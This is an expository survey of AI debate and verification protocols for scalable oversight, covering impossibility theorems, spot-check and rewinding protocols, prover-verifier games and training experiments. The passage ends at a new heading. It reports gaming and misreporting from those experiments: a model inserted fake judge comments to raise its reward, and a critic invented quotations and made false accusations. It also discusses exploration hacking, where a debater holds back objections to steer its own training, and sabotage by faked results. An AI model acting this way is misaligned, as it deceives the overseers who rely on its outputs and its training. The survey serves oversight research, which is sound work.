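Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) showed in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover protocol can work with every oracle and still let the judge ask far fewer questions than the computation does. For some computations that ask a random oracle t questions, the number of questions the judge must ask grows in proportion to t.

Their main idea also works for a simple survey. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question and reports whether an odd number say yes. Each person's answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the number who say yes is actually even. Alice picks one person at random, pretends that this person gave the opposite answer, and otherwise does what an honest prover would do. If that person had really given that answer, "odd" would be correct, and an honest prover could convince the judge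 by sending the same messages Alice sends. The judge can therefore detect the lie only by asking the person Alice picked.

A judge who asks 100 of the 1,000 people will miss that person nine times out of ten. To accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time, the judge would have to ask at least 334 people.

Alice's trick takes no more computing power than honest play, so the theorem also covers protocols that use cryptography and only have to withstand provers with limited computing power. A second theorem shows that for some claims that a witness exists, the prover's messages must be about as long as the witness, even if the judge can ask far more questions.

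Debate avoids the problem because Bob knows whose answer Alice changed. He names that person, and the judge asks one question.

### The case against the second debater

Chen and colleagues would still prefer to do without Bob, the second debater. They object that debate needs two AI systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. They worry most about needing a truthful side, because that requirement relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI model.

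This is a fair objection, but debate training is meant to produce a truthful debater rather than start with one. Still, if the two debaters learned to cooperate against the judge, or if neither could find a flaw, the judge would have no other protection. A single-prover protocol protects the judge without relying on a second debater, but it works only for certain computations.

### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues get round the impossibility theorem by excluding fragile computations like the survey. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. (If a wrong answer changes a later question, the later answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the new question.)

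Suppose the caffeine review asks people about 200 studies, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 20 of the verdicts were wrong. Then ε is 0.1. If Alice reports a false conclusion but does the rest of the computation correctly, she must have falsified at least 21 verdicts. The judge picks 20 studies at random and asks people about them. The chance that none of the 20 has a false verdict is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

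One of the published protocols makes 2/ε checks, which keeps this chance below 14% for any ε. For ε = 0.1, 132 checks would bring it below one in a million. The number of checks depends on ε, not on the size of the computation, so a review of a million studies would need no more checks than a smaller review.

Barnes and Christiano had already considered using random checks when only many errors could overturn a conclusion. The new protocols also let the judge confirm, without reading all of Alice's answers, that the conclusion follows from them.

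### Holding Alice to her answers

Spot checks work only if Alice fixes her answers before she learns which ones the judge will check. The protocol with 2/ε checks uses cryptography for this:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and lists every question and answer. She then uses a hash function to compress the list into a short string, which she sends to the judge.
2. She proves that she knows a list that matches this string and leads to her conclusion. The method for this proof, due to Kilian, also dates from 1992.
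3. The judge picks entries at random, and Alice reveals them with short proofs that they come from the same list.
4. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and rejects Alice's claim if any answer differs.

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists that compress to the same string, so this protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against every prover. It uses a type of proof in which the judge reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that supports the conclusion.

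That proof assumes the list is fixed, but Alice supplies the entries as the judge asks for them. When later questions depend on earlier answers, she could switch between several false lists, all close to the truth. The protocol prevents this by making her send a checksum, a short summary of the list, at the start.

For example, suppose the true answers to four questions are all no, and Alice can falsify at most one. She can choose from five lists of answers, one with no yes and four with a single yes. If the checksum is the sum of the positions of the yes answers, the five lists have checksums of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Once she has sent a checksum of 3, she has to answer yes to the third question and no to the others.

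The checksum needs about two entries for each error it allows. With a million questions and ε = 0.1, it would have about 200,000 entries. The judge can shorten it by relying on less robustness than the computation has. Treating ε as 0.001 cuts the checksum to about 2,000 entries but raises the number of spot checks into the thousands. The cryptographic version avoids this trade-off.

### An oracle that is a polynomial

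Chen and colleagues' other approach allows fragile computations but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to a polynomial G that encodes all her questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. If she is honest, F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) for every number z, including numbers that don't correspond to any question in the computation. The judge picks a random z, gets G(z) and F(z) from Alice, and queries the oracle once.

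If even one of her answers is false, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a few points. With a million questions, a polynomial oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible values of z, her chance of passing this check is less than one in 10³⁰. Like the hash-based protocol, this one assumes that the prover has limited computing power.

The method restores the algebra that the proof of IP = PSPACE relies on, but it can't be used with a person as the oracle. Chen and colleagues suggest it for databases, because a standard formula extends any table of data to a low-degree polynomial. But evaluating that polynomial at a random point generally requires every entry in the table, so for something as large as the web, the judge would need a trusted party to evaluate it.

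### What robustness costs

Robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that depends on a few human answers doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. How to formalise this is one of their open questions.

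The condition can exclude even their opening example, in which a language model writes a long legal contract and someone must verify that every passage is correct. If the computation outputs "acceptable" only when every passage passes, then one bad clause changes the output, so the computation isn't robust. In a debate, Bob could point to a single bad phrase, like those Robert Moses put into New York's laws. Spot checks would usually miss it, though they could show that at least 90% of the clauses are probably fine.

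The judge also has to check nearly everything in the arguments that cause trouble in recursive debate. When every one of 1,000 steps must hold, ε is less than 1/1,000. Both ε-robustness, which counts wrong answers, and ρ-stability, which limits how errors in probabilities spread, exclude long chains of this kind. The protocol doesn't test whether a computation is as robust as the judge believes. If ε is smaller than the judge believes, a few false answers may be enough to produce a false conclusion, and the spot checks will probably miss them.

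The judge must also have a description of the computation, even if the computation is too long for the judge to run. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where nobody knows how to do the task, which may be the most important case for a system much more capable than its supervisors.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a more efficient way to hold Alice to her answers. If she is an AI model on a computer that the judge controls, the judge can save her state just after she has worked out her answers. The judge can then ask for one answer, restore the saved state, and ask for another. She doesn't know what else the judge has asked, so she can't adjust her answers to fit. Cross-examination uses copies of a debater for the same purpose, but here the judge asks the questions.

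Rewinding replaces the cryptography, and the protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues wanted to avoid cryptographic assumptions partly because AI is putting them under closer scrutiny. When they wrote, the AI-discovered refutations of the exponential time hypothesis were still under review. If correct, those results also lead to a faster algorithm for the problem whose difficulty keeps elliptic-curve encryption secure.

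The guarantee fails if Alice can store anything outside the saved state. If she could write to a file or send herself a message, she could leave notes about earlier questions, so the judge has to isolate her completely.

The table compares the four protocols, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of levels when later questions depend on earlier answers.

| Method | Condition | Questions to the oracle | Sound against |
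|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | ε-robust computation | about d/ε | every prover |
| Hashing | ε-robust computation | 2/ε | provers with limited computing power |
| Polynomial oracle | oracle of low degree | 1 | provers with limited computing power |
| Rewinding | ε-robust computation | about 1/ε | every prover the judge can fully rewind |

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol, using the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation fed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of its guesses were a given digit, such as 5. They ran it on 50 images, with between 256 and 67 million views of each. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, regardless of the number of views.

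That number depends on how robust the computations were. The median ε was about 0.31, so the judge needed 77 random checks to bring 0.69ⁿ below 2⁻⁴¹, the limit the researchers set for this part of the protocol. If ε had been 0.01, the judge would have needed about 2,830. The researchers chose images for which ε was at least 1/8 in the smallest computation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how robust real tasks are.

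At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The direct computation was unusually fast because the classifier's answers had been worked out in advance and only had to be looked up. The researchers report only runs with honest provers, so the experiment measures running time, and the claim that cheating fails depends on the theorem.

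### Signed answers

Trusted signatures also get around the impossibility theorem. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider an oracle that digitally signs each answer. Alice can't forge a signature, so in the survey she couldn't claim that one person had said the opposite. The judge can then use standard cryptography to verify any computation quickly, robust or not, without an opponent.

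Signatures work well when the oracle is a database on trusted hardware. They are less attractive when the oracle is a person, because Alice needs a real signature on every answer she uses. In debate and in the spot-check protocols, a real person answers only the judge's questions. With signatures, someone would have to judge all 200 studies, so the total human effort would not fall even though the judge would spend less time.

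Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. For example, a company might want to prove that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test without revealing its structure. The researchers proved that no protocol can do this for every computation with an ordinary oracle, even if the judge is allowed to run for longer than the computation. The judge can't check a test result without submitting the molecule. Debate has the same limitation. Signed answers remove it, because the judge can check that a signed result exists without seeing the structure.

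### Training the prover and the judge

In all these protocols, a theorist writes the judge's procedure. In a prover–verifier game, the judge, called the verifier, is a model trained to tell good arguments from bad ones while a stronger prover learns to convince it. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, where the prover's only goal was to argue convincingly for yes. They studied when an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, is also a valid proof system.

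In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics problems, where the prover had to choose an answer and write a solution that a weaker verifier could check. They trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing correct solutions in one and for convincing wrong solutions in the other. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that people working under time pressure found the resulting solutions easier to check.

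The prover's solutions were easier to follow, but it got only 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by dividing the prover's work between two models. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

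| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

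Kim and Lee prove that, at an equilibrium of their game, the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution, whoever produces it. But the proof assumes that at least one of the available verifiers can always tell right answers from wrong ones, which a weak judge can't do. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, so it gives no guarantee about the models in the experiment.

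The same caution applies to the other trained verifiers. Anil and colleagues, and later Hammond and Adam-Day in their 2025 work on neural interactive proofs, connect soundness to equilibria, while Kirchner and colleagues measured an effect. In each case, a verifier that has learned to reject the wrong solutions it saw in training may still accept one from a prover that is stronger or behaves differently.

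Self-proving models come with a guarantee for each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. Suppose a model outputs 7 as the largest number dividing both 91 and 35. It can also output the equation 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7 as proof. Because of this equation, any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide 7, so the program only has to check the equation and confirm that 7 divides both numbers.

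The program is sound against every possible prover, so bad training can't make it accept a wrong answer more often than its small error limit allows. Training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer, which Amit and colleagues measure as an average over a set of questions. However, the method requires an existing proof system for the task, and nobody has one for judging whether a study is well designed.

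### When a person does the checking

Zhang and colleagues put a person in the verifier's role and allow for mistakes. The person puts a series of checks to a language model and accepts its claim only after enough of them pass. If the chance that a false claim passes each check has a known upper limit, the person can cap the overall risk of accepting one, whatever the model does. The theorem assumes this limit, so it has to come from the task.

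Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts but breaks one of its 20 requirements. Checking one requirement at random misses the problem 95% of the time, so the organiser would need 59 random checks to reduce the risk of approving the schedule to 5%. Checking all 20 in order would be quicker. If each check also has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a requirement that is met, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing all 59.

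Multiplying two large tables of numbers is a better case, because an algebraic test can detect an error anywhere in the result. The person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares them. A false result passes each test with probability at most one half, so five tests reduce the risk of accepting it to about 3%. At the same rate of human error, a true result passes all five 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not measured how reliably people do either kind of check, because a second language model played the verifier in their simulations.

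AISI lists as an open question what guarantees prover–verifier games can provide, and asks for problems that matter in practice where these games provably can't ensure safety. The impossibility theorem already gives such problems for a random oracle. It is still unknown whether human judgement is similarly hard to predict on the questions people care about.

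## Whether trained debaters reach the honest outcome

The theorems about debate guarantee that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them, and relying on a real debate requires both. For example, the soundness proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a suitable strategy exists for Bob, the estimator, but gives no practical way to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced the protocol and left open the central empirical question of how to apply the paper's recommendations when training language models.

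### Learning from verdicts alone

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat learning as a mathematical problem of its own. Earlier analyses mostly assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In this model they have to work it out from the judge's verdicts:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives, and Alice answers it.
2. Alice argues for her answer, and Bob argues against it.
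3. The judge announces which answer the debate supports.
4. The next question arrives.

The debaters know which judges they might face, but not which one they have. For each possible judge, the right answer to a question is the one Alice can defend against every reply, so debaters who identified the judge would know the right answer to every question. But nobody tells them whether an answer was right, and a verdict is only partial evidence, because Alice can win with a wrong answer if Bob argues badly. Lechner and colleagues count Alice's wrong answers, regardless of who wins the debates.

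In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly. Alice has two arguments, one strong and one weak, and doesn't know which is which. If she uses the strong one, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the weak one, the judge agrees with Bob. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob then contradicts her, she loses and tries something else, but if he agrees, she wins and has no reason to change.

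Bob's goal is usually stated as losing as few debates as possible in the worst case. This allows him to agree with Alice, because in the worst case she always has an unbeatable argument, so every strategy is equally good. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the debates that Bob loses but could have won, which they call his regret. To minimise regret in this example, Bob always contradicts Alice, and she then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If he agrees instead, she is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average.

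The number of wrong answers is always at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Whenever Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has some way to win. Either he finds it, which adds to Alice's regret because she could have won with the right answer, or he misses it, which adds to his own.

This matters less for training than for the theory. If Bob learns from the results of actual debates, he can improve only by winning more of the debates that he is able to win, because he loses the rest however he plays. Ordinary training therefore already pushes him in the direction that Lechner and colleagues recommend.

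### Opponents and partners

Their most striking theorem concerns a problem that debaters can learn if they cooperate but may not learn if they compete. The problem has one main question, whose answer is unknown, but the judge always answers it correctly, whatever the debaters argue. It also has infinitely many side questions. The answer to each is no, but when Alice argues for no, Bob can win unless she guesses which of two arguments works for that question.

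Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, since they learn the answer to the main question from the first verdict on it. Opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time indefinitely. Alice's worst case is an endless run of new side questions, where she can't avoid losing half her debates. Guessing at random every time on the main question also loses half the debates, which is no worse by this standard, so it counts as optimal.

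The paper describes learning as impossible for the opposed debaters, which is too strong. An Alice who remembered the first verdict on the main question would also be optimal in the worst case, and she would make at most one mistake even with Bob still opposing her. The example shows that minimizing worst-case regret does not guarantee learning. Training rewards Alice for every extra win, so it would presumably teach her to remember the verdict.

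The cooperating pair is also, in effect, a single learner with the goal of giving right answers, which is what debate training is supposed to produce. The zero-sum rule is a precaution against debaters misleading the judge together, so a theory that assumes good intentions can't show that the rule is unnecessary.

An experiment with language models has the same limitation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In one condition, the models defended their answers before a weak judge. In the other, they looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers.

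| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Cooperation did better, but the judge contributed little to it. In 605 of 607 cases, one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the answer the models had agreed on. Jiang and colleagues didn't train the models on either method. They assume the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method. The result is useful if the models are honest but sometimes wrong, and it is little evidence about how to supervise models that might be dishonest.

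### The price of a wrong verdict

Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who sometimes errs. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters may have to make with a perfect judge if they don't use randomness. For every d, there are problems in which k wrong verdicts can force on the order of k times d mistakes.

Suppose the same question comes up repeatedly and there are 40 possible arguments. If the answer is no, none of them can make the judge say yes. If the answer is yes, exactly one of them can, and nobody knows which. Each debate has room for two arguments, so the debaters can try them all in 20 debates. If Alice alternates between yes and no during those debates, she makes ten mistakes.

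If the judge may give up to five wrong verdicts, the debaters can't rule out an argument until it has failed six times, because the first five rejections might have been wrong. With the same approach, they need 120 debates, and Alice makes 60 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for every question, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

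Debaters who use randomness can keep the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd, which limits the damage but still allows it to be large. The proof places the wrong verdicts on the few debates that would have revealed the answer, where they do the most harm. A careless judge would seldom err on exactly those debates, so the proof more closely matches a judge who reliably fails to understand the one good argument.

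These theorems assume learners that can compare every possible judge with the full history so far. Neural networks instead learn by making small adjustments to their weights, and only experiments can show whether that process leads them to the honest outcome.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first complete training experiment with prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They debated answers to questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages often several thousand words long. Much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

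Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated Bob at every iteration and Alice at every fifth. Neither of them clearly learned anything:

- Bob's accuracy on the subclaims stayed around 60%, with no upward trend.
- Alice's average reward was mostly negative, with a few positive spikes that didn't last.
- The measure of how far Alice had moved from the original model stayed almost flat.

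Versions of Llama with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities were all close to 0.5 even though he could read the passage.

The experiment also departs from the theory in several ways:

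- **Size.** The soundness theorem needs a Bob with more computing power than Alice. Here they began as copies of the same small model.
- **Bob's training.** The training penalised Bob by the squared error of each probability, using the stronger models' labels. It therefore never tested whether betting against Alice teaches him anything.
- **Joint probabilities.** The labels scored Bob on one subclaim at a time, whereas the theory needs a joint distribution.
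- **Length of training.** With an update every fifth iteration, Alice had only about 20 updates in the main run.
- **Stability.** Guan and Hou used the 2025 account of stability, which the July 2026 revision replaced. They tried to meet the condition by checking the last subclaim several times and taking a majority vote. This makes the label more reliable, but it has no effect on how far an error about one subclaim spreads to the claim above it.

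Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the failures are structural and not just a result of the experiment's scale. Any of the limitations they list (small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims) could explain the result. They also describe agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but Alice barely changed during training, so she can't have learned to exploit much.

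The experiment shows that the incentives can't work until the models can split a claim sensibly and give meaningful probabilities. Small models apparently can't do this for long passages. In future work, Guan and Hou plan to start with these skills, training Bob until his probabilities are reliable before letting the two models adapt to each other.

### Training against a critic

Simpler forms of debate have done better. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a story that the weaker judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, and choosing more persuasive arguments helped further. That year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, debate of this kind did not significantly beat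 asking the weak judge directly.

Neither team trained its debaters with reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt at training had failed to raise judges' accuracy significantly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then reported a gain of four percentage points on reading comprehension. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the result doesn't show which answer a trained debater would choose.

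In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice chooses her own answer to a competition-style mathematics problem and presents a solution. Bob criticises the solution, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob's is the remaining share.

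The researchers compared this with training in which the judge sees only Alice's solution. They also trained a model on the true answers to see how much a perfect judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. The two-point difference is modest, and the researchers admit that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

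More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob. Without him, it fell after the peak while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Staying near the peak is an advantage when nobody knows the true answers, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

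Some of that durability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained Alice on only about half of each batch. These changes could make her learn such tricks later, but they wouldn't obviously raise her highest accuracy.

The theorems about equilibrium assume that both sides eventually stop finding better replies. In practice, two players can keep changing strategies in response to each other and return to ones they used before. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching debaters from different stages of training. Alice improved until training was about 40% complete and Bob until about 25%, and they saw no clear cycles. This is some evidence that the debaters' strategies had stabilized.

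But Bob did not become honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Because he got a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice, he had almost stopped conceding by the end. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem. In a version with a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question.

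In a zero-sum debate where Alice is right, Bob can win only by confusing the judge, so training rewards him for doing that. The 2018 theorem guarantees that he fails when Alice plays perfectly and the judge makes no errors, but it doesn't guarantee that he argues honestly. His dishonesty might be acceptable if only Alice's answers are used after training. It would be a serious problem if people relied on Bob's objections, as they would in doubly-efficient debate.

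The judge also sided with Bob on almost every problem when the rules let him write as much as he liked, and his criticisms grew longer. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also mention a similar experiment by another team, in which Alice's accuracy rose even as Bob learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

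In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same accuracy as before. The result is only mildly encouraging, as they acknowledge, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model acquired in training.

### When a critic helps the judge

Training on a judge's verdicts works well only if the verdicts are accurate, so it helps to know when a critic improves them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any models. A debater called Alice proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole task. For comparison, Alice also argued for her answer without a critic. The 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles all had answers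 that a program could check.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by agreeing with everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
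| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage. The judges also did less of their own reasoning when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one.

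Five pairings are too few to establish the cause. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a summary by the same team updated in June, attributes the split to whether the judge is above some threshold of capability. The two explanations have different implications. If there is such a threshold, a stronger critic won't make up for a judge who falls below it.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rounds changed few verdicts and made no measurable difference to the scores.

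Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, got a similar result in 2026 with a different method. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Selecting the solutions that did best with the judge imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highly without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear further difference.

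This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic, probably because choosing among 50 solutions applies much weaker pressure than a long training run. In training, Alice can learn one trick that works on every problem, such as imitating the judge, and an unchanging critic may never counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks. Its main comparison also used only 28 problems, at about $500 each for the debaters' statements.

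Debate has worked better for people than for some weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a clear improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

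### The missing test of obfuscated arguments

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether language models produce obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou had this problem in mind, but they didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Elasky and colleagues set the problem aside as not directly applicable, on the grounds that the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. That doesn't fit the many-layered arguments that Barnes and Christiano constructed. A better reason is that the debates Elasky and colleagues ran were too short for the problem to arise.

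A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest. They kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two separate ways. Bob learned to label her solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy. But Bob would have had the same difficulty if he could tell that an answer was wrong but couldn't find the error. The researchers did not examine these debates in detail, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

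To test for obfuscation, an experimenter would have to ask Bob both to judge the conclusion and to name the false step. If he was confident that the conclusion was false but identified the false step no more often than chance, the argument would count as obfuscated. The experimenter would need to know where the flaw was. For factoring this is easy, since anyone can multiply two primes and keep them secret, but Barnes and Christiano doubted that such artificial cases would defeat debate in practice. For ordinary questions, experts would have to find the flaws. The test should also include long arguments for true conclusions, to see whether the judge still accepts them.

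The tasks in these experiments are very different from the arguments that the theory is about:

| Experiment | Task | Form of the debate | Debaters trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | questions about long passages | shallow tree of subclaims | yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | competition mathematics | solution, criticism and sometimes a reply | yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | programming and puzzles | answer and two rounds of argument | no |
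| Arcadia Alignment | programming, formal proofs and puzzles | solution, criticism and sometimes a reply | no |
| Jiang and colleagues | expert multiple-choice questions | five rounds | no |
| Carro and colleagues | claims about technology | three statements each, up to 100 words | no |

Only Guan and Hou had their debaters split a claim repeatedly, and their models couldn't do it coherently. In the other studies, the judge read the whole exchange. A solution followed by one criticism is a debate of two statements, which in the 2018 analysis corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The case for debate depends on much longer arguments, which might contain a million claims and have the judge check only one. Arcadia Alignment plans to study rules that encourage debaters to split problems into simpler subclaims, but has not yet published results.

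The passages in QuALITY are long, but arguments about them are usually short, and both debaters can read the text. Most of these tasks are therefore closer to doubly-efficient debate, where both sides can work through everything. They are suitable for studying whether Alice or Bob learns to manipulate the judge, but much less suitable for studying obfuscation, because a Bob who knows that the conclusion is false can usually check every step of an argument with only a few dozen steps.

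## Judge errors and other premises outside the theorems

Even if training found good debating strategies, a developer would need more than a debate theorem before relying on the resulting system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what else would have to be true. A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose.

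Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company at slightly above human level. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre.

### The four claims

The developer would have to defend four claims in turn:

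| Claim | What a debate theorem can support | What rests on experiment or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Good strategies exist that need only limited computing power | Training finds them, and the debaters don't hold back |
| 2. Debaters who play this way are almost always right | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full search of all the arguments | The full search gives true answers, and small errors don't change them |
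| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Nothing | Training continues for as long as the system is in use |
| 4. The remaining errors can't do serious harm | Nothing | Experts have thought of every way the agent could do damage |

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for the theorems in the first two rows. The full search would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every branch. Nobody could run it in practice, and no theorem shows that its answers would be true. For example, Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debates, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to stop her. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence for stability blank.

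The protocol's designers expected it to return no answer to questions without a stable argument. That would make instability harmless, but the published theorems don't guarantee this behavior.

Experiments have so far tested only small parts of the case. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, say they test one narrow prerequisite, whether debate helps a weak judge reach more accurate verdicts on problems with checkable answers.

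### Debaters that hold back

Training can reward only behavior that a model tries. Suppose Bob knows a devastating objection to Alice's work but never raises it, because he doesn't want training to reinforce such objections. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The scores would level off as if both debaters had reached their best strategies, so the developer could easily mistake the plateau for success.

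The first claim therefore requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get one. One idea is to have a trusted model write many replies to Alice and keep the best. If the best of 1,000 replies from a weaker model beat Alice more often than Bob did, Bob would clearly be missing better replies. Another idea is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls, but this might not help if Bob keeps holding back during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will need new methods for looking inside the models.

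They admit that their belief that exploration is the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch". Training might also get stuck for ordinary reasons, with each debater unable to improve by small changes even though a very different strategy would do better.

### Honesty after training

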